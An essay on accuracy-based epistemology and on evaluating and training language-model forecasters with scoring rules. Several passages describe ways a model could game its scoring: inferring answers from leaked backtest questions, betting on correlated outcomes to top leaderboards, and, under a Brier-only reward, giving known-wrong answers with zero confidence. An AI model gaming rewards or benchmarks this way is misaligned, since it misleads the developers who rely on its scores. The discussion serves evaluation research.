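Another question is whether so many propositions deserve equal weight. Joyce and Weatherson support their measure with an example. One forecaster gives a 75% chance of a storm on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it will come on Thursday instead. Another forecasts no rain on either day. It rains on Thursday only. Scored on the two days separately, the first forecaster has the higher total penalty, 1.125 against 1, although she was right that a storm was coming. Over all the propositions about the two days, her average penalty is 0.28 and the other forecaster's is 0.50.

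That is a good reason to score some compound propositions, but most of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ in Emily's case are huge either-or statements that nobody would consider. Someone who rejects extensionality could give them less weight. If the eleven simple propositions have more than about 65% of the total weight, the original bribe is once again worth taking. Joyce and Weatherson also concede that Greaves's argument may work against people who score only a short list, such as the many meteorologists who grade rain forecasts day by day.

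### Accepting the bribe

Greaves acknowledges that intuitions about Emily are divided, and some consequentialists may hold that she should deny the first child is there. On their view, it is reasonable to accept one glaring error in exchange for ten correct beliefs, and the choice looks irrational only because people rarely face such trade-offs.

This position has consequences that are harder to accept. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that the aim of accuracy sometimes requires incoherent credences. In Carr's version of his argument, you will manage a handstand exactly if your credence that you will is at most 0.5:

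| Credence in success | Credence in failure | What happens | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | You succeed | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | You succeed | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | You fail | 1.125 |

The incoherent credences in the first row do best. This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which compares forecasts with the outcome held fixed. It shows that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent one scores better whatever happens. The forecast in the third row does beat the first in this sense, since its penalty is 0.125 rather than 0.25 for a success and 1.125 rather than 1.25 for a failure. But anyone who adopted it would fail, and so would do worse than with the incoherent credences. Anyone who defends taking Emily's bribe because it makes her more accurate has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify incoherence here.

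### Judging a credence and judging the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein think that the puzzle confuses the question of whether Emily's credences fit the world with the question of whether adopting them would have good effects. They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs, like the detective's record, are good when they match the world, not when they change the world to match them.

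Write I(b, w) for the inaccuracy of credences b if w is the actual world. Konek and Levinstein judge the act of adopting b by

Σ c(w if b were adopted) · I(b, w),

and the credences themselves by

Σ c(w) · I(b, w).

The second formula uses the same probabilities whichever credences Emily is considering. If she believes what she sees, she expects a total Brier penalty of 2.5 for her own credences and 6 for the bribed ones (1 for the first child and 0.5 for each of the others). She therefore prefers her own credences, even though she knows that adopting the bribed ones would leave her with a penalty of 1.

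Once she takes the bribe, she knows that all ten children will come out, and her evidence still shows that the first child is there. Credences of 1 in all eleven propositions would have no penalty, while hers have a penalty of 1. Konek and Levinstein conclude that she ought to prefer those other credences and is therefore irrational. Taking the bribe may still be the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. They compare it to reading your sister's diary, which might also make your beliefs more accurate, though epistemic rationality doesn't require it.

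They apply the same test to two other cases from Greaves. Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. Alice hopes for a promotion, and her insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she doubts that he will.

| Case | Chance of the event if the credence is x | Adopting this credence has the lowest expected penalty | Credence that Konek and Levinstein allow |
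|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 1 − x/2 for each of ten children | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone with this theory would first examine x, which is Emily's credence that the visible child is there and Alice's credence that she will be promoted. If the boss instead promotes Alice exactly when her credence is below one half, every credence she could have is irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this and blame the world for putting her in an impossible position.

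The distinction between credences and acts doesn't condemn the bribed Emily unless she is also required to respect her evidence. Once she has credence 0 in the first child and 1 in the others, her own credences give an expected penalty of 0 for what she believes and 1 for the credences that are in fact perfect, so she has nothing to regret by that calculation. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate inaccuracy from the chances she knows when they conflict with her credences. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, because someone could design a bribe for being wrong about the chances themselves.

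### Carr's question about expected accuracy

Carr doubts that the second formula gives anyone's expected accuracy in the ordinary sense. If you know what a quantity will be, your expectation of it should be that value. Honest Emily knows that the bribed credences would have a penalty of 1 if she held them, yet the formula gives 6, because it counts their inaccuracy in situations where the other children stay inside, which can't arise if she has those credences. Carr concludes that the formula compares lists of numbers with the truth, even in worlds where nobody has those numbers as credences, and doesn't measure a person's beliefs at all.

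Carr thinks supporters of accuracy face a choice. They can use the ordinary formula, which takes account of the effects of belief, but they must give up coherence in some cases. They also lose propriety, because on the ordinary causal calculation no measure of accuracy ensures that people with coherent credences always expect those credences to do best. Or they can keep the second formula and the familiar rules of probability, but they can't defend those rules by saying that people who follow them expect to be closer to the truth. Carr prefers the second option, but says it still needs a justification.

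Her main example is a handstand that works like Bob's leap. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of success will equal your credence in it. Suppose your earlier credence in success, assuming the teacher was right, was 0.5. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then requires a credence of 0.5. The ordinary formula favours 0 or 1, because either credence would be guaranteed to turn out fully accurate. Carr argues that 0.5 is at least permissible, since the teacher's statement doesn't favour success over failure. It would also be strange if the same evidence supported certainty in either direction but nothing in between.

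This case is awkward for a reply that distinguishes credences from acts. Carr makes the point against an earlier version of that reply, which Joyce gave in a 2013 talk. Nothing is wrong with a credence of 1 in the handstand once you have it, because you will then succeed. Any mistake would lie in the move from the evidence to that credence. Konek and Levinstein's test evaluates only the credence you end up with, so it allows 1 as readily as 0.5.

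They reply to a related objection from Carr with an analogy. If you want to give your partner a birthday present she wants, you could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want them. The present would match her wants perfectly, but this isn't what people mean by choosing a good present. Similarly, they say, the rules of rationality are a means to accurate credences only when the credences conform to the world, not the other way round.

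The analogy explains why Emily's ten correct beliefs don't make up for the false one, but it also changes the aim, because if accuracy were all that mattered, it would make no difference how she achieved it. Carr suspects the second formula works because it follows the evidence, though she says nobody has yet shown how or why it does.

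## Forecasting benchmarks whose questions decide which model looks better

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Its designers usually choose the questions without meaning to favour any model, but their choice can decide which model comes first, even if every model answers all the questions honestly.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with fifty questions about kinds of events that happen 50% of the time and fifty about kinds that happen 5% of the time. Always reporting these base rates gives an expected Brier score of about 0.149, as in the earlier tournament with the same mix. Suppose model A predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but reports 50% on the others. It scores 0.125. Model B reports 5% on every rare-event question but lowers its average penalty on the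 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It scores about 0.10, so it looks clearly better.

Model A can't catch up by getting better at rare events, because it is already perfect at them. Reporting the base rate on all fifty adds only 0.024 to the average over the hundred questions, so perfect foresight saves no more than that. The result also depends on the mix:

| Even questions out of 100 | Model A (perfect on rare events) | Model B (better on even questions) |
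|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.058 |

Model A wins if fewer than about a third of the questions are even ones.

Skill with very rare events can sometimes make up for being unable to tell 40% chances from 60% chances, though Paleka and colleagues conclude that it never can. Telling those chances apart lowers the penalty only from 0.25 to 0.24, which is less than A gains on each rare event. To reach 0.15, B has to separate events with an 18% chance from events with an 82% chance, which takes real skill. Under the logarithmic rule, the same forecasts would score almost the same, about 0.35 for A and 0.34 for B.

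### Questions that have already resolved

The cleanest way to test a model's forecasting is to ask it about future events and wait for the answers, but this can take months or years. Researchers often backtest instead, asking the model to forecast from a past date on questions whose answers they already know.

Paleka and colleagues show how this can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher can use this question in 2025 only because she died in 2022. If she had still been alive then, the question would have stayed open until 2026. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is no. The designer has selected questions by outcome, like the newspaper that reviews only forecasts of events that happened, so the model again scores best by reporting certainty.

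One published set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 asks whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have resolved that question so early, so its inclusion reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the set and at least 10% of another. Even at 3.8%, if all the events happen, these questions add 0.024 to the average Brier score of a model that honestly gives each event a 20% chance. They add nothing to the score of a model that infers the answers and gives each event 100%. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if researchers could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.

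Other designers have language models write questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One such question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have given it almost no chance. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in its dataset are this specific, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

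They also trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the dataset and gave it no news. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%, but only 55% and 59% on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Since it couldn't have known what happened, it must have picked up clues in the wording. Some designers add altered versions of their questions that have the opposite answer, but many of these are still too specific. Questions generated from news also miss outcomes that journalists don't report. If a company closes in early 2025, few journalists will write about its third-quarter revenue that year, so nobody generates the question whose correct answer is zero.

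### Questions that depend on the same event

Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a model that assumed one result would have done very well or very badly on them. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that decides whether every event in a long list has a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. If a model always reports 2/3, its expected logarithmic penalty per question is 0.64 if it guessed the coin flip correctly and 0.87 if it didn't. An honest model reports 50% and gets 0.69 either way.

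The bet is worse on average, at 0.75, as it must be under a proper rule. But if two models bet in opposite directions, one of them will almost certainly top the leaderboard, ahead of the honest model. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet like this. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that a single election can't decide every comparison.

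They also recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, and measuring how much a model improves on human forecasts it could have copied. Ideally, they would test a finished system by whether it profits on live prediction markets. They have shown that the flaws make the results hard to trust, but not that any published result would change.

### One threshold out of many

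Writing a yes/no question about a quantity also means choosing a threshold. "Will there be more than 200 cases?" tests a forecast only at 200. A full probability distribution gives a probability for every threshold, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier penalties at all of them.

Suppose there turn out to be 300 cases. A cautious model gave a probability of 50% to 100 cases and 50% to 300. A bold model gave 10% to 100, 60% to 300 and 30% to 3,000.

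| Model | Chance of more than 200 cases | Brier penalty at 200 | CRPS from thresholds of 100 to 300 | CRPS from thresholds of 300 to 3,000 | Total CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bold | 90% | 0.01 | 2 | 243 | 245 |

The bold model scores much better at the threshold of 200 but much worse overall, because it assigned a high probability to a huge outbreak.

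Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, report a similar reversal among 29 language models from seven providers. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their main test uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. Computer players play against each other, and the researchers stop each game, give the language model a written report on it, and ask how the game will continue at seven horizons.

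The questions come in pairs. A yes/no question might ask whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. The matching continuous question asks how much they will have, and the model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models do better.

| Forecasts | Score | Correlation |
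|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Continuous questions, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Continuous questions, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Continuous questions on four quantities that often fall, all horizons | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts, scored at one threshold | Brier | +0.50 |

The last two rows are the best evidence because their scores come from identical forecasts. The four quantities are money, territory, population and number of cities. For each, Merrill and colleagues took the median outcome across 55 game worlds as the threshold, then used the model's percentiles to calculate the probability it gave to a higher outcome.

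They trace the reversal to the 90th percentile. More capable models raise it to follow fast growth, while their 10th percentile hardly moves relative to the outcomes. If the growth then stops, the high percentile is far above what happens. Simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined gave a correlation of −0.62. Series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop did not show the reversal. (The main text reports +0.61 for these, while an appendix describes the correlation as null.)

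The pattern also appears in real data on 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine. The correlation under the CRPS was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. At sixteen weeks it was −0.40, yet more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The harm therefore seems to come mostly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, which few seasons reached. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the logarithmic score or Brier scores at several high thresholds, but their results suggest those thresholds would have to be very high.

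The CRPS itself weights errors by their size, so an error of a million cases counts a thousand times as much as an error of a thousand. In the measles data, some of the best models had average penalties of around 400 cases, while three others were above 100,000. Most outcomes were above the models' 90th percentiles, so a minority of enormous overestimates must account for the largest averages. I think such overestimates are a real fault in a forecaster, but how serious they are depends on how much they harm the person using the forecast.

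### Limits of the study

Freeciv is a simulated world, and success there may not carry over to real politics or economics. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.42 correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, barely excluding zero. The result also depends on which quantities are included. When Merrill and colleagues dropped money from the four that often fall, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

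They also found negative correlations for COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose these cases because the trend had already broken. This is selection by outcome again, and they acknowledge that it means they can't estimate how often models fail like this in practice. The measles data don't have this problem, and influenza showed no reversal.

The models usually saw only unlabelled numbers. When the researchers named the country and starting date, the COVID-19 correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, but doing so made no difference for hyperinflation. Capability also varies with a model's age, maker and training. In a comparison of four Llama 3.1 models, both greater size and further training after the initial stage made the forecasts worse. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't cover later ones.

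### Base rates and paired comparisons

Designers can make a score easier to interpret by comparing it with a simple baseline on the same questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, they compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved yes.

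| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

A score of 0.19 looks much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but always forecasting the observed base rate already gets about 0.216. More than half of the apparent skill comes from one answer being more common than the other. The base-rate score is a slightly too demanding baseline, because nobody could have known the exact rate in advance.

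Li and colleagues compare two models by averaging the difference between their penalties on the questions both answered, so each question's difficulty affects both models. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses the same method and argues that the uncertainty in a single system's Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions are. In the Polymarket study, Qwen 32B beat the smaller Qwen 7B by 0.024, while Opus 4.6 was 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1. The two Sonnet models did not differ significantly.

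The result of a paired comparison still depends on which questions are in the set. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on sports (0.195 against 0.205) but worse on science and technology (0.178 against 0.159). A designer who included more sports questions would shift the comparison in Sonnet's favour.

The pairing also leaves out any question that one model failed to answer. Sonnet 4.6 has no usable forecast for 350 of the 1,502 later questions. Li and colleagues don't fill in the missing forecasts, because the failures aren't random and any substitute would bias the result. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating the difference on answered questions, but someone who needs a forecast every time would count the failures against the model.

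The study also treats all the later questions as new to the Claude models, although it gives January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. Only 664 of the 1,152 questions in the Sonnet comparison resolved after both models' training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 didn't win the comparison, even though its training data may have included some of the answers.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

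ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problems of backtesting by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. The institute releases 500 questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and half generated from databases, so models that join at different times answer different questions.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe how the benchmark corrects for this. For the database questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model,

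penalty = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + chance,

and estimates the levels and difficulties together. The idea resembles the item response models that researchers use for human tournaments. Suppose the superforecasters average 0.10 on an old set of questions, and a newer model averages 0.17 on a later set. An intermediate model answered both sets and scored 0.14 on the old one and 0.20 on the later one. The later set therefore seems harder by 0.06, which puts the newer model at 0.11 on the old scale, close to the superforecasters.

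This works only if the intermediate model was equally skilled both times. If it did worse on the later set because its training data had become out of date, the adjustment would overstate how hard the later questions were and make the newer model look better than it is. The superforecasters, who took part in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison between them depended entirely on such links.

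For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's own forecast. A model that copies the market exactly therefore gets an adjusted penalty of zero, and a model can expect to do better only where it has information the market doesn't. When GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions in late 2025, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and it had copied 26 of the 122 exactly. The benchmark also has a leaderboard for models that don't receive the market forecasts.

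The mix of questions still matters after the adjustment. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. The overall score now weights market and database questions equally. According to *The copier line*, a forum post about the benchmark's code, the superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a database question.

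The leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). This change of scale doesn't affect the ranking, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50%. An addendum to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. With hundreds of independent questions, the average Brier score varies little, so exaggerating gains almost nothing.

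In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against those old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for percentiles, which could reveal errors like those Merrill and colleagues found.

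FutureX, another benchmark, compares systems head to head on each week's questions and calculates a rating from the results. The forecasting system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked first on FutureX for three consecutive weeks. It also did best on a second test, but its developers' own software generated the questions. They switched off the part of the software that targets a forecaster's weaknesses, which makes that result more credible, though results on outside questions are better evidence.

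### When models and people answer different questions

A model can end up with an easier or harder set of questions without choosing it. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) starts with 120 questions and removes, for each model, those that began before its training data ended. This keeps models from remembering the answers, but it also means that each model is tested on a different set. The published percentages imply that 55 questions remained for GPT-5.4 and 118 for the older GPT-4o.

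Without search or other tools, GPT-5.4 answered 52.7% of its filtered questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 53.4% of its own. Before filtering, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all 120 questions right, so it answered about 83% of the 65 removed questions correctly. The filter was probably necessary, but the two filtered scores don't show which model forecasts better because they cover different questions. Since GPT-4o's training data ended earlier, its set should include all 55 of GPT-5.4's questions, and a paired comparison on those would be fairer.

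People also skip questions, which can make a bot look better. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls bots competitive in Metaculus tournaments, but a bot's rank can depend on how many questions the other participants answer. Suppose a bot places 40th out of 500 and is one of only 50 participants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. If it is also 40th among those 50, it is in the top 8% overall but well below the middle of that group. The other 450 all rank below it, and if the tournament adds up points, many of them may rank low because they skipped questions, not because they forecast badly.

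Metaculus avoided this problem when it compared professional forecasters with bots in spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. On those 99 questions, Metaculus compared the professionals with the bots that finished in the top ten. Choosing bots by their final rank favours the bots, because some will have ranked highly partly by luck, but the professionals still did better.

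## Language models trained on some questions and tested on others

When developers use a scoring rule to train a model, and not only to evaluate it, the choice of questions affects the model's credences as well as its score. In the four-proposition example, the credences in C and D got worse for no stated reason while the score on A and B improved. Training on A and B can cause both changes, because all of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Changing them to lower the penalty on one question can change the answer to any other.

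### How training on one question changes another answer

Suppose A is true and developers train a model on A alone under the Brier rule. Write b_A and b_C for its credences in A and in an unscored proposition C. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers (1 − b_A)² fastest, and b_C then changes by about

2η(1 − b_A) · (∇b_A · ∇b_C),

where η is the size of the step and ∇b lists how fast a credence changes with each parameter. The product in the second bracket is positive if the same adjustments raise both credences, negative if they raise one and lower the other, and zero if the effects cancel or the two credences depend on different parameters. The truth-value of C doesn't appear in the formula. If training raises both credences, this improves the model's credence in C if C is true and worsens it if C is false.

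The same thing can happen to whole subjects. Suppose a model gives 90% to every answer, but only 60% of its trivia answers are right. Training on trivia teaches it to say 60%, and it then says 60% about everything else too. On trivia, its Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. The effect on another subject depends on how good its answers there already were:

| Share of answers right in the other subject | Brier score before | Brier score after |
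|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A model can give bad credences on unscored questions without knowing which questions count, so they are not evidence of a strategy. The training has failed to transfer if scores on those questions stay the same, and has degraded the model if they fall. To game the rule deliberately, the model would have to recognize which questions are scored and answer the others differently for that reason. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that a randomly chosen set of questions counts and checking whether it answers the rest differently.

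### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state its confidence q that its answer was right, and used the reward

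v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The reward includes the extra v because the Brier rule scores the model's confidence that its own answer is right, so by choosing an answer, the model also chooses which proposition is scored. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues mention this as a risk of earlier methods that rewarded only calibration, but they don't report seeing it. It could happen without planning, since a model that sometimes produced such answers by accident would receive high rewards for them and so produce more.

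With the full reward, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic penalty doesn't ensure this because it has no upper limit. If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, that answer earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0.

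Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In a second experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and five other datasets.

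| Trained on | Reward | Calibration error, trained subject | Calibration error elsewhere | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |
| Mathematics | None (untrained) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47.8% |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 0.26 | 0.49 | 52.5% |
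| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50.9% |
| Mathematics | The same, after a warm-up | 0.08 | 0.18 | 43.8% |

The usual reward improved calibration in the trained subject but worsened it in other subjects. Adding the Brier penalty nearly halved the calibration error in other subjects, which is clear evidence that calibration can transfer. But after training on HotpotQA, the error in other subjects was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA, so anyone who tested only the trained subject would greatly overestimate the model's calibration in the others. The figures for other subjects are averages, so they can improve even if calibration on one dataset gets worse.

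The warm-up in the last row consisted of 500 worked solutions with comments on what might be wrong with them. It gave the best calibration on questions the model wasn't trained on, but accuracy on those questions was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the same training without the warm-up. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

The models also reasoned about their uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could explain part of the gain. Asking the model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA to reason this way lowered its calibration error on other questions from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.26 even without this reasoning, so the reward seems to matter more than the reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

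### A Brier reward that did not transfer

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, got a less encouraging result with a closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fixed its answers in advance and trained it only to state the probability that each answer was wrong. They trained it on trivia and general-knowledge questions, then tested it outside those subjects on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

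| Version of the model | Calibration error, trained subjects | Calibration error, mathematics | Right answer ranked above wrong one, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Untrained, asked to reason first | 34.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Trained with their own reward | 7.2% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

The last column is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

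In mathematics, the model trained with the Brier reward had almost the same calibration as the untrained model. But the trained model also reasons before giving its probability, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and the trained model's calibration error was 50% higher than that row's. It still became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is possible because a model can rank its answers well and still be far too confident in all of them.

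Jenane and colleagues base the model's reward on an estimated probability of error, not directly on the truth-value. To estimate it, they sample several answers to each question, measure how much these differ in meaning, and use questions with known answers to convert that measurement into a probability. The reward depends on the absolute difference between the model's report and this probability. Scoring by absolute difference is improper when the target is 0 or 1, but here the target is a probability the researchers have already computed, so the model earns the highest reward by reporting that probability or anything within 0.05 of it.

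Jenane's team compared the Brier reward with their own method, using one model and one outside dataset, so their result is weaker evidence than it first appears. It also conflicts with the average improvement that Damani and colleagues found over six datasets, including GSM8K. Damani's team trained answers and confidences together and adjusted all the parameters, while Jenane's team trained only the confidences, through a small set of added parameters. Either difference might explain the conflict, as might the training questions, and neither study separates their effects.

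### The truth-seeking study

Measures other than calibration might also transfer, and *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested a wider range of them. The paper comes from a project in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports safety research at the AI company Anthropic. It is part of the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, which starts from the observation that models can do mathematics and write code but are poor at philosophy and theoretical research on AI alignment.

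The researchers define truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. They list seven ways a model can fail at it, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs, repeating common wisdom and hiding conceptual confusion. They found potentially useful measures for six of the seven.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to forecast events, using the Brier score as the reward. On similar forecasting questions, this produced better forecasts than showing the model examples in its prompt or training it to imitate good answers. The model's calibration improved, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Its resolution also improved, meaning that it got better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Imitation improved resolution by less and made calibration worse.

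The gains rarely carried over to other measures or domains. Across all the kinds of training, about half of the tests of this showed no benefit or a loss, and none showed improved accuracy on forecasting questions. The only two substantial transfers were each within a single domain. Training on forecasting accuracy made a model's forecasts more consistent with one another, and training for consistency on conceptual questions made its answers to them less confused. The Brier reward also made the model somewhat less inclined to choose answers for their acceptability, but it worked poorly after training that rewarded the model for mentioning considerations people had raised.

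The figure of about one half covers every kind of training, not just training with Brier rewards. It also doesn't show that training usually does harm. If training had no effect elsewhere and the measures were noisy, about half of the changes would be negative by chance. The measures probably are noisy, since even the best AI judge of conceptual answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. The researchers describe the study as stage-setting and not conclusive. I read it as evidence that transfer is unreliable, not as evidence of gaming.

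### Accuracy on a chosen set doesn't identify beliefs

These experiments mostly treat the number a model states as its credence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would justify attributing beliefs to a model at all. Economists can pay people under a proper scoring rule to reveal their credences, but a language model can't receive money, so Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for a representation of truth. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes the internal activity produced by a sentence and estimates whether the language model treats the sentence as true.

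They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate about subjects on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, which includes obeying the laws of probability, covering combinations such as "A and B", and giving the same result when someone rewords a sentence. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and job applicants. The model should also use it to produce its answers. There is evidence of this if researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain.

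Accuracy on a chosen set of claims can't establish coherence or uniformity, because researchers can only test accuracy on claims they can settle. On those claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Suppose one representation tracks truth and another tracks what is easy to verify online. They agree on a thousand well-known facts and differ only on claims outside that set, so any scoring rule applied to the set gives them the same score.

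Herrmann and Levinstein had found a real case of this in earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell had built probes that classified over 80% of sentences correctly, but their dataset contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes therefore hadn't detected a coherent representation of truth.

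Uniformity is even harder to infer, because a model could use one mechanism for cities and another for numbers, and testing cities more thoroughly would not reveal this. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They consider this weak evidence against uniformity and acknowledge that better methods might find a common pattern.

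The fall in calibration outside HotpotQA is inconclusive, because a model could represent its beliefs the same way everywhere but know less about some subjects. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because the facts of an imaginary world are also coherent, so the criteria have to be used together.

### Testing probabilities without knowing the answers

Coherence has the practical advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the answers to the questions, which scoring rules require. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1.

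Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions with two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Telling the model who the director is shouldn't make the question harder, so its confidence shouldn't fall. The researchers measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, confidence fell on 31% of questions after the model was given the first answer. Some of these drops may be due to the small number of samples, though Matta and colleagues report that many were substantial. When they asked the model to state its confidence instead, confidence fell on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was close to 100% throughout. Common ways of lowering calibration error left this incoherence unchanged.

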